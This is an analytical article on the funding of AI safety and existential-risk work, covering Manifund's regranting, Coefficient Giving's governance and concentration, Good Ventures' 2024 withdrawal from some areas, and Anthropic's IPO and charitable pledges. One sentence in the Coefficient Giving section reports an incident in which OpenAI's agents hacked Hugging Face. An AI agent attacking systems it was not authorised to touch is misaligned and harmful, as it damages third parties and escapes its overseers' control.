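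One former manager explained in the comments on Manifund's launch that the fund's managers score each application and the fund pays for those whose average is high enough. One manager's strong support may therefore not be enough, whereas a Manifund regrantor, like a recommender in the S-process, can fund a project alone. The former manager preferred the fund's method and said he made better grants as part of a team. Chen thought voting made sense for grants above perhaps $100,000 but would slow down small ones too much.

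Manifund is faster than the Long-Term Future Fund once a regrantor is interested, but its one-week figure counts only the time after the regrantor recommends a grant. Someone who posts a proposal can wait indefinitely for a regrantor to notice it, and in 2023 regrantors generally preferred projects they had started themselves. An applicant to the Long-Term Future Fund should at least get an answer. The fund is in a transitional period in 2026, so both the answer and any payment may be late.

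Neither Manifund nor the Long-Term Future Fund has a secure income. Manifund's 2023 regranting would have been tiny without D, and Open Philanthropy turned down its request for money that year. In early 2024 Manifund hoped to move $10 million to $100 million within the year, according to its *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*. In 2025 all its programmes together moved about $6 million, and it expects about the same in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund takes donations from the public, though Open Philanthropy has historically been one of its largest supporters. The fund now gives away roughly $3 million a year, less than it once did, and has not published a report on its grants for a long time.

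Public and private funding also depend on each other. If a project is too sensitive to publish, Manifund tells the applicant to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund and other private funders. If every funder worked in public, those applicants would have no funder to apply to.

### Whether publicity improves grants

Publicity has exposed conflicts of interest. Soon after the 2023 launch, an anonymous commenter asked why Weinberg, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had $50,000 to give away, and pointed out that she was Chen's girlfriend. Chen replied that they had just married, that D knew about the arrangement, and that using the site herself would help her build a better one. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had not wanted the role at first. Other commenters thought the criticism was needlessly hurtful. Some suggested that $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough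 to test the site, but her budget stayed the same.

Conflicts of interest are also easy to find in later grants. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000 in the 2025 round. Two of them, who together gave $60,000, worked at the AI Futures Project. One wrote that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects, and the other attached a conflict-of-interest note. In 2023 Tristan Hume, an engineer at Anthropic, directed $150,000 to MATS, and Manifund noted in its review that many MATS alumni go on to work at Anthropic.

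The grant went ahead in each of these cases. Disclosure lets a donor avoid a regrantor next time, but it has done little to stop the disclosed grant itself.

The best evidence that publicity helps is its effect on other funders. Hoogland was fairly sure that Hubinger's public support had helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 to a survey of AI safety research after one of its staff found the project through a post by Manifund. Relying on public recommendations saves funders from repeating each other's work, but it also makes their judgments less independent. If Hubinger had been wrong about Timaeus, his mistake could have led another funder to make a much larger grant.

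Seeing each other's plans can also make regrantors hesitate. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but hoped somebody else would pay. Weinberg's matching offer was one way to resolve this.

The published reasons are much less useful as criticism. Regrantors explain the grants they make but don't have to explain the ones they decline, so the record is mostly praise. All the comments Manifund displays beside the eight largest projects of the 2025 round are favourable. This is partly because people rarely fund projects they dislike, but regrantors also have little reason to publish doubts about applicants they will meet at the next conference. One exception was Gleave, who publicly raised concerns about the inexperience of SaferAI's managers while giving it $100,000.

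Publicity may help eye-catching pitches raise money. A proposal to cure tooth decay with modified bacteria reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News and raised $40,600 from ten backers, though it had nothing to do with existential risk. But larger sums have mostly gone to applicants with established reputations and personal contacts. Epoch, for example, received five times as much for a proposal with almost no public detail.

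The Future Fund had kept its regrantors' names private to protect them from lobbying, which was a reasonable concern. On Manifund's profile page *Neel Nanda*, a moderator has deleted a comment and reminded people not to ask regrantors for donations there. Publishing grants also reduces applicants' privacy. One early commenter noted that a grant for medical expenses would appear in every web search for someone with an unusual name, a problem a John Smith wouldn't have. In 2023, Chen put the chance of Manifund changing its policy within a year at about 30%, but it has continued to publish its grants.

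Manifund uses the public record itself. In 2023 it gave Hubinger and Abramovitch an extra $50,000 each for the grants they had found, and Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) picks out several people for their early bets on Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Apollo. Manifund had hoped donors would do the same and add money to the budgets of regrantors who chose well. Very few did in 2023, and most individual donors preferred to pick a project themselves.

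## Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving: a field with one main funder

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, while Manifund's regrantors gave away $2 million in their whole 2025 round. Most of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from one married couple.

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. Instead of hiring staff for the foundation, they worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to set up a separate research project. The project became independent as Open Philanthropy in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 to show that it now works for many donors. Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria, farm animals and housing, so its total giving is much larger than its spending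 on existential risk.

### Who advises and who decides

Coefficient Giving consists of several legal entities. Most of its staff work for either a company that investigates and recommends grants or a nonprofit that does research, neither of which makes grants itself. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the grants come from the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and an "action fund", a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity.

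The company and the research nonprofit each have a board of four. Tuna chairs both boards, and Moskovitz and the chief executive, Alexander Berger, sit on both. Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell, holds the fourth seat on the company's board, and Rakesh Mehta holds the fourth seat on the nonprofit's. If Tuna and Moskovitz vote together, the other two can't outvote them.

Tuna is also on GiveWell's board. GiveWell says that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving cover no more than 20% of its running costs. This limit doesn't apply to their much larger funding for the charities GiveWell recommends. An additional $3.5 billion brought that commitment to $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

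Good Ventures owns its money and can turn down any recommendation, so the couple could refuse a grant even without their board seats. It used to do so very rarely. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a discussion thread started by one of Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote that Good Ventures had rejected approximately none. People therefore treated "Open Philanthropy is funding this" and "Open Philanthropy recommended this to Good Ventures" as equivalent. The two have been quite different since 2024, because Good Ventures has ruled out some kinds of work in advance.

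### How a grant gets approved

A staff member, the primary investigator, takes charge of a possible grant, talks to the organisation and judges its plans and budget. Investigators also practise predicting the main results of the grants they approve, so their judgement can be checked later. A typical grant then needs active approval from only one other person, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The recommendation goes to whichever entity or donor will pay.

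Coefficient Giving introduced the single approval to save time. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

With two people deciding, the process resembles regranting with a central check, except that both work for the funder. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's was probably not a big gain in efficiency. But regranting can bring in people who disagree with the funder's staff, which a comparison of costs leaves out.

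Grantmakers in a small field often have personal ties to their grantees. Berger disclosed in the same letter that his wife had joined MATS, an AI safety training programme and longstanding grantee. Coefficient Giving discourages staff from joining other organisations' boards, though it sometimes allows it, and bans them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

### Six times as much for AI in two years

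Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. More than $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

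The organisation committed more to AI in August 2026 than in all of 2025. This seems to have surprised even Berger, who had warned in March that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because staff would spend time helping create new organisations that could grow later.

Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for the hurry. Its leaders think AI could transform the world within a few years, and they expect other rich donors to arrive soon. An organisation needs time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to it than the same amount in two years. A third reason is that the main donors want to spend faster. Reid called this the primary reason for the increase in giving, though his announcement was about global health.

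Some existing grantees have grown very quickly as a result. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not share their developers' aims, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four years.

Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so a grant to Redwood also pays for outside scrutiny of AI companies. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that such scrutiny is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

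### The $160 million grant to Resolution

Resolution, the research organisation that Timaeus joined, is led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grant is larger than all the grants and investments the FTX Future Fund made in its first four months combined. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands 160m commitment* (2026), the grant is about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

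Resolution wants to use AI to speed up research into mathematical and other rigorous evidence that an AI system will behave as intended. It launched in June 2026 and announced the grant in July. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, whereas a Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months.

The grant has two parts, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*:

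- a base of $108 million, which includes a small budget for regranting to outside researchers and shared services
- another $52 million that depends on a combination of successful hiring and how much computing power the research needs.

Roughly a third of the money is therefore conditional. If Coefficient Giving thought it was equally likely to pay all of the $52 million or none of it, the grant's expected cost would be $134 million. Resolution can plan for the full grant, and if it can't find enough good researchers, Coefficient Giving can spend the $52 million elsewhere.

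Making the grant conditional deals with a problem that Zvi Mowshowitz saw in 2021, when organisations with large grants felt pressure to spend them. But it can also create pressure to hire quickly, because an organisation that does so gets more money. The announced conditions also concern the people and computers Resolution will use rather than its discoveries. It could hire everyone it wants, receive the full $160 million and still make little progress on alignment. Tying the money to results would be difficult for research this uncertain, especially since Resolution counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result.

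Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success. Until then, it would probably have to shrink drastically if Coefficient Giving decided not to keep funding it after the base grant ran out.

### How concentrated the funding is

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of technology culture and a critic of the field, published a map of funding for AI safety groups. She attributes about $2.034 billion of the $2.879 billion total, or 71%, to Coefficient Giving.

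Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of every participant's share. The index is 1 if one funder provides everything and 0.1 if ten funders provide a tenth each. Coefficient Giving's 71% share alone contributes 0.71², or about 0.50. Because squaring gives small shares much less weight than large ones, the other 29% adds little unless it comes from very few funders.

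Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration.

| Source of the other money | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Very many small donors | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Five equal funders | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| One funder | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Many small donors, plus a new funder as big as Coefficient Giving | 0.34 | 2.9 |

The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 0.18. AI safety funding would still be well above that even with a second funder as large as the first.

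Weiss-Blatt's total is unreliable as an exact figure because it mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. Suppose Coefficient Giving gives $100 million to an intermediary, which passes it all on, and other donors give $100 million of their own. Coefficient Giving has supplied half of the $200 million. Counting the intermediary's grants as a separate source raises the total to $300 million and lowers Coefficient Giving's share to a third. If the intermediary's grants are left out but $100 million that Coefficient Giving might give next year is added, its share rises to two-thirds. These errors could cancel out or be quite large.

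Weiss-Blatt also had to decide which organisations to count, and a critic who wants to show a large, connected network has a reason to count many. But her main finding is plausible, since Coefficient Giving's own figure for AI in 2025, $351 million, was about ten times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire round that year and nearly 60 times what Manifund moved.

The index also depends on who counts as the funder. About a fifth of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures. If the same were true of its AI grants, Good Ventures' share of Weiss-Blatt's total would be about 57%, and its contribution to the index would fall to 0.32. The 0.32 is more useful for judging what would happen if Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving, while the 0.50 better describes how much depends on the judgement of Coefficient Giving's staff.

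### What happened when the donors changed their minds

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several smaller areas and would not take on new causes by default. Those areas made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one field. It said its leaders had taken on more subjects than they had the time and energy for. The foundation, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and it acknowledged that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

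Neither organisation published a list of the areas. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*, a reader listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration). Berger had confirmed digital minds, and he apologised to the affected grantees.

| Grantee | Reliance on Good Ventures | What happened next |
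|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | About half its budget | Another funder planned to cover the gap to the end of 2026 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 80–90% of its funding | The same funder planned to cover the gap to the end of 2026 |
| New York University's wild animal programme | About $200,000 a year | An exit grant, then about 18 months from the same funder |
| Rethink Priorities | Much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals | Insect work funded through 2026, with no secure funding for the rest |

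The Navigation Fund, a new foundation backed by Jed McCaleb, became the replacement funder for all four charities within months. McCaleb has also supported rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The charities still depended on one donor, and the Navigation Fund was due to decide in late 2026 whether to keep supporting them.

The Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on how to help wild animals, was spending about $4 million a year, including $2 million from Open Philanthropy under a grant that ran until June 2026. According to its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the Navigation Fund planned to give about $1 million for the following six months. This would make the organisation's reserves last three months longer at its current budget, or five months longer if it cut the budget by 40%.

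Wild Animal Initiative wanted to keep most or all of its staff, so it mainly cut its grants to academics. It planned to spend $670,000 on regranting in 2025 instead of $2 million. Good Ventures' decision therefore reduced funding for researchers who had no grant from Good Ventures itself.

Still, these grantees were much better off than the FTX Future Fund's. Nobody demanded money back from them, and the Wild Animal Initiative had two years' notice. Good Ventures' *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)* (2024) records a $200,000 "exit grant" to the university.

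Lightcone Infrastructure is the clearest case in existential risk. In 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million for it over two years, including a $370,000 exit grant for its work outside the web forum LessWrong (*Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023*, 2023). Open Philanthropy's staff were already ending some of their support but still wanted to fund the forum. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped accepting any recommendation to fund Lightcone. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone as saying this was because it did "rationality community building", which is work for a movement that aims to reason more carefully and has close ties to AI safety. Pollock also quotes Lightcone as saying that, as far as it knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI staff thought the forum was very much worth funding.

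### Why Moskovitz withdrew

Moskovitz spent hours answering questions below Berger's post. Readers suspected that he was worried about bad publicity, but he said this explanation was too narrow. Each area also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he wanted to save for work he believed in strongly. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time, for example, without becoming convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

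His objection to the rationality movement was stronger. He thought it welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held at least one unpopular but correct view. He had disagreed with the results of too many grants to trust the process by default, and he couldn't get to know every grantee himself. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do good on balance.

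Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that this amounted to a blacklist, because Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety and could no longer get a grant for it. He also thought that interest in strange ideas had drawn people like Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin to the field, so a funder that avoids such ideas could put off similar donors. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought the movement had become less appealing to other funders. Neither had much evidence beyond the donors they knew.

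One donor's reservations can determine whether a whole subject gets funded. Berger called the reliance on Good Ventures a "structural risk" when he announced the withdrawal. Still, a donor is entitled to stop funding work he doesn't believe in, and recipients may be better off with a grant from someone who does.

Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025. It reopened funding for work on digital minds and agreed to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-term future. The reversal may have come too late for any researcher who left digital minds in 2024 for lack of money. Moskovitz was also among the initial funders of Lightcone Commons in 2026.

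### Whether a foundation should have this much power

In *Just Giving* (2018), the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich argues that large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy. Customers can leave a bad company and voters can remove a bad government, but a foundation has no customers or voters to hold it accountable. Its grantees have little reason to tell it that it is wrong, because they want another grant. The public also bears part of the cost, because the donors' tax deductions reduce government revenue.

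Reich still thinks foundations can justify their existence by supporting a wider variety of public goods than a majority would vote for, and by trying long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid.

Tuna accepts the description but sees it as an advantage, because a foundation doesn't have to justify itself to voters or shareholders and so is freer than governments and companies to support work that may take decades or fail completely. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, when the risks seemed speculative to most people. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the program now trains around 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

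These early grants are a good example of the experiments Reich has in mind. His argument from variety is harder to apply to a field where one adviser directs most of the money. It would be easier to apply if the adviser's staff often disagreed and could act on it, and the single approval may help a little with that.

Funders who don't answer to voters or shareholders can still be cautious. In 2019, Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund. Tuna regrets that it then acted slowly, in part to wait for more research. Berger expects that working with more donors will tempt his staff to be more cautious.

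Another defence is that the donors rely on experts. Tuna says she was more drawn to global health but came to share her colleagues' urgency about AI, partly because she trusted the people who knew the subject best. This is a reason to think the grants are better than a rich couple would choose alone. But Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement, and the experts' knowledge can't improve decisions that the donor makes in their place.

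Good Ventures also publishes its grants, and as a private foundation it has to list them in its tax return. Weiss-Blatt would probably have had much less to map if Good Ventures had worked through a private company. However, *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* said that Open Philanthropy's grants database generally left out money from other donors, to avoid taking credit for their work. As those donors' share grows, the database shows a smaller share of the funding the organisation influences. Moskovitz also said he would explain fewer decisions, because every explanation gave people in effective altruism something else to dispute.

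### The charge of a "doomer" lobby

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on Weiss-Blatt's research, which traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried.

A 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project went further, putting Coefficient Giving at the centre of a network that had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. The $5.9 billion is close to what Tuna and Moskovitz have given to all causes, so it probably includes a lot of money for malaria nets and hen welfare. The report also named the Future of Life Institute as a recipient, although nearly all of the institute's income now comes from Buterin's gift. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called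 the New York Post's article about the report deceptive.

The critics are right that many groups with similar views share a funder. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade rich technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. This spending supplied people to AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government, for example through the Horizon fellowships. Moskovitz is also one of the biggest donors to the Democratic Party, so Republicans have an understandable reason to be suspicious of policy work he funds.

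The claim that the money manufactured public distrust has much less support, since most of the money was aimed at elites. Reaching the public through social media is a recent change of strategy, and it hasn't always worked. All the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. Its paid work with popular creators did far better, and one collaboration got 1.6 million views.

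A common funder doesn't prove coordination either, because it can choose groups that already agree with it. But the effect on policy may be similar, because groups that disagree with the funder have less money to hire people and publish research. Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of avoiding anything that looked right-wing. Other commenters on *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* pointed to its past grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian origins, and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Good Ventures' decision in 2025 to consider more right-of-centre AI work suggests that Habryka was at least partly right about AI.

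### Criticising a funder

Habryka told Moskovitz that people were becoming afraid to say or work on things that might cost them funding. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it and offered to try to reduce it.

It is hard to tell how common this fear is, because people who are afraid don't usually say so in public. Habryka was the most persistent critic in these discussions, and Lightcone had already lost its funding, so he had less to lose than most grantees. At least one charity rescued by the Navigation Fund reportedly didn't want to be named, for fear of bad publicity. But plenty of grantees have criticised Open Philanthropy publicly over the years, several of them under Berger's post.

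Readers suggested that Good Ventures could give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which would then have no obligations to it. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team told him that critics would still blame Good Ventures for every grant. This had already happened to him in San Francisco, where people associated him with Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because a group that received a 2019 grant for unrelated work later supported Boudin.

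Habryka agreed that an endowment wouldn't protect the couple's reputation but thought it would make funding more diverse. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute supports both points. The institute became independent of him, but five years later he felt he had to say publicly that he disagreed with it.

### The search for more donors

Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for much of the concentration of funding. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a similar programme meant to attract new funders, and said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him. One commenter replied that Tallinn was better placed to fund such projects, since Open Philanthropy's money would have made them less independent. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and explained that when FTX appeared, it had felt as though the field was finally getting more large donors.

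Coefficient Giving has since put much more effort into finding other donors. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025. Other donors' share of its funds rose from about 15% in 2024 to about 20%, but existential-risk organisations may have gained little from this. Its first pooled fund, which raised $104 million to spend over four years, was for reducing lead poisoning.

Some new donors add money to a Coefficient Giving programme and let its staff choose the grants, while others ask for advice and make their own decisions. Either kind would help a charity if Tuna and Moskovitz stopped giving. But if the staff lost confidence in a charity, donors who had left the choice to them would stop funding it at the same time as Good Ventures.

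## Anthropic shares as the next source of money

Many of the rich donors that existential-risk organisations hope to win over hold shares in Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It charged $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion in the base offering, a record for an initial public offering, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

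The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and lost 13% on the second. Fortune reported that they fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December.

### Four pools of shares

Shares from four sources could fund charity. Faisal cites estimates by the news site TechCrunch for two of them, the company's own fund and the employees' gifts. Those estimates appear to use a price of about $95 a share, so the table shows them converted to the offer price.

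| | Value at $83 a share | What is binding | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Nothing, legally | Each co-founder |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Little, even after the stockholder approval it needs | Anthropic |
| Employees' gifts and company match | about $66 billion | Gifts already made | Each employee |
| Earlier investors' shares | not public | Gifts already made | The investor, or the charity that now owns the shares |

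The first three pools total about $248 billion, or 18% of the shares that existed before the flotation. Anthropic's own figure is roughly 20%, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

Most of this money can't be donated yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Such restrictions, called lock-ups, stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares just after a company goes public. Founders and early investors normally accept them too.

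### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity. If that 80% is worth $112 billion, their total equity is worth $140 billion, an average of $20 billion each. Each co-founder can choose the causes and timing, and could change their mind. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", although he thinks the sense of peril around AI should make these donors act faster.

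Founders often hold on to shares to keep control of their company, but Anthropic's co-founders have less reason to. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they jointly own a company that holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. They could give away their other shares and keep that majority. However, a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors.

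The flotation also gave the shares a quoted price, so the co-founders can now deduct the full market value of shares they give to a private foundation, at least once they are free to sell them. This may make setting up their own foundations, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did, much more attractive than it was a year ago.

Turning the pledge into cash will take time. It is larger than the entire base offering, so selling it all within a few months would probably lower the share price, even though Anthropic's shares trade in a far deeper market than Shiba Inu ever had.

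### The Public Benefit Fund

A month before the flotation, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a plan to put 5% of the company's shares, about 847 million, into a new fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were the offer price, the rise by early December would have been just under the 50% needed for the first addition.

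Stockholders have to approve the plan. If they vote after the flotation, the co-founders can probably pass it alone with their 50.1%.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving. Under this structure, the shares don't really leave Anthropic until the fund sells them or gives them away, and no payout rule requires it to do either. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad.

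Anthropic said the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay specific groups of people, or offer bolder help to workers who lose out because of AI. By 21 October it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The fund could become one of the largest sources of money for work on existential risk, or give nothing to it. If it pays for outside research on AI safety, Anthropic will be choosing the people who judge its own products.

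### How the employee match works

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half of them take part in a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of shares. The reported terms depend on hiring date. For people who joined by 2024, Anthropic adds three shares for every share they give, on up to half of their stock. For later hires, it adds one for each share given, on up to a quarter of their stock. Austin Chen of Manifund noticed the reduced match on Anthropic's careers page and asked on his page, *akrolsmir's shortform*, whether anyone knew the reason.

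If an early employee with 40,000 shares gives the maximum of 20,000, Anthropic adds 60,000 and charity receives 80,000. If a later hire with as many shares gives the maximum of 10,000, Anthropic adds 10,000 and charity receives 20,000.

The next table shows what happens to a gift of 10,000 shares if the charity keeps them.

| | Shares in total | At $83 | After a 45% rise | After an 80% fall from $83 |
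|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 10,000 | $830,000 | $1.20 million | $166,000 |
| One to one | 20,000 | $1.66 million | $2.41 million | $332,000 |
| Three to one | 40,000 | $3.32 million | $4.81 million | $664,000 |

After an 80% fall, even the gift with the best match is worth less than the employee's own shares were on the day of the flotation. The match gives no protection because Anthropic pays it in shares too. If Anthropic had added $2.49 million in cash instead of 30,000 shares, the charity would still have about $2.66 million after the fall, but only $3.69 million after the rise. A charity can get most of that protection by selling the shares as soon as it is allowed to.

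Faisal puts the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's matches at $53 billion, or $2.30 per dollar pledged. If Anthropic matches every pledge in full, about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from early employees, whose pledges are matched three to one, so they will decide where most of this money goes.

Anthropic issues new shares for the match, which dilutes other shareholders' stakes. At $95 a share, a $53 billion match would require about 560 million shares, a dilution of about 3%. The reporter Cory Weinberg found in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company had shown prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its charitable commitments. The matching shares have no voting rights, but shares of that class generally become ordinary shares when sold to an outsider.

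An employee cannot take back shares already moved into a donor-advised fund, but a promise to give later may be much easier to break.

It is less clear how freely employees made these promises. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) reports that a former employee remembered Anthropic asking him in an early job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. He agreed, but resigned before he received any shares. The current programme is optional, and half the staff evidently feel able to stay out of it.

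### What earlier investors hold

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues supplied most of the money in the next round, but FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold their stake to repay creditors, so it no longer belongs to a donor.

Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reports that he told The New York Times he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety". The newspaper expected the stake to be worth billions. A spokesperson said the couple had transferred it to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

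Unlike the co-founders' pledge, the transfer is binding, because a charity can't hand the money back to its donors. The couple may still have a lot of influence over how the nonprofit spends it. If the nonprofit is Good Ventures, its 2025 tax return should list the shares. The owner and size of the holding remain uncertain until the couple or a filing confirms them.

Tallinn's pledge to tie his giving to the price of ether expired at the end of 2024, so he can sell, keep or donate any Anthropic shares he still has, subject to any lock-up.

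### Several donors, one share price

Suppose a charity raises $2 million a year in equal amounts from five donors: one of Anthropic's co-founders, two of its employees, an early investor, and a foundation that owns some of the shares. The donors decide separately, but all five have a financial stake in Anthropic, so the charity's funding is more concentrated than it appears on paper.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Anthropic's shares fall by 80% within two years, and that each donor cuts their gift in proportion. The table compares these donors with five whose wealth comes from unrelated assets, each with the same chance of the same fall.

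| | Unrelated assets | All in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of yearly income | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Chance of losing nothing | 59% | 90% |
| Chance of losing more than half | about 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 10 |

The average is the same in both cases, and the charity with the Anthropic donors is more likely to get through the two years without a loss. But it is about 200 times as likely to suffer a loss that would force it to lay off most of its staff. This is correlated exposure, where donors look independent but one event can affect all of them.

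Spreading donors' holdings across AI companies would reduce their risk only a little, because bad news about AI would probably hurt all the companies at once. A fall in Anthropic's share price could also hurt donors who own no AI shares, by lowering prices in the rest of the stock market.

The assumption that gifts fall in proportion to wealth is probably too pessimistic for the richest donors. After an 80% fall from the offer price, the co-founders' pledge would still be worth $22.4 billion, more than 60 times what Coefficient Giving directed to AI in 2025. The assumption is less likely to be too pessimistic for an employee with a mortgage and an uncertain job.

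### Chen's questions about a crash

In October 2026 Chen wrote a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy and collected comments from about five people. He published them a week after the flotation in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). He began with the chance that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies would lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years.

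One commenter, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed higher than Claude's estimate of 10%. Someone else pointed out that AI systems are now better than people at forecasting, so the field could use them to estimate the chance. Their estimate would be better than five people's instincts, but a charity would still have to decide what to do about a risk of 10% or 20%.

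Chen also asked how exposed safety funding was to the AI industry. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like AI companies' employees and the charity that part-owns OpenAI, had large financial stakes in AI. Neither man has published a full list of his investments, so this is a guess, but a reasonable one because both invested early in Anthropic. One commenter said that Anthropic employees seemed to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but wasn't sure they were right.

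Another suggested that a crash might be fine, "because funding is worth much less in that world". If the shares collapsed because AI had stopped improving, dangerous systems would be further away, so researchers would have more time and a dollar spent this year would matter less.

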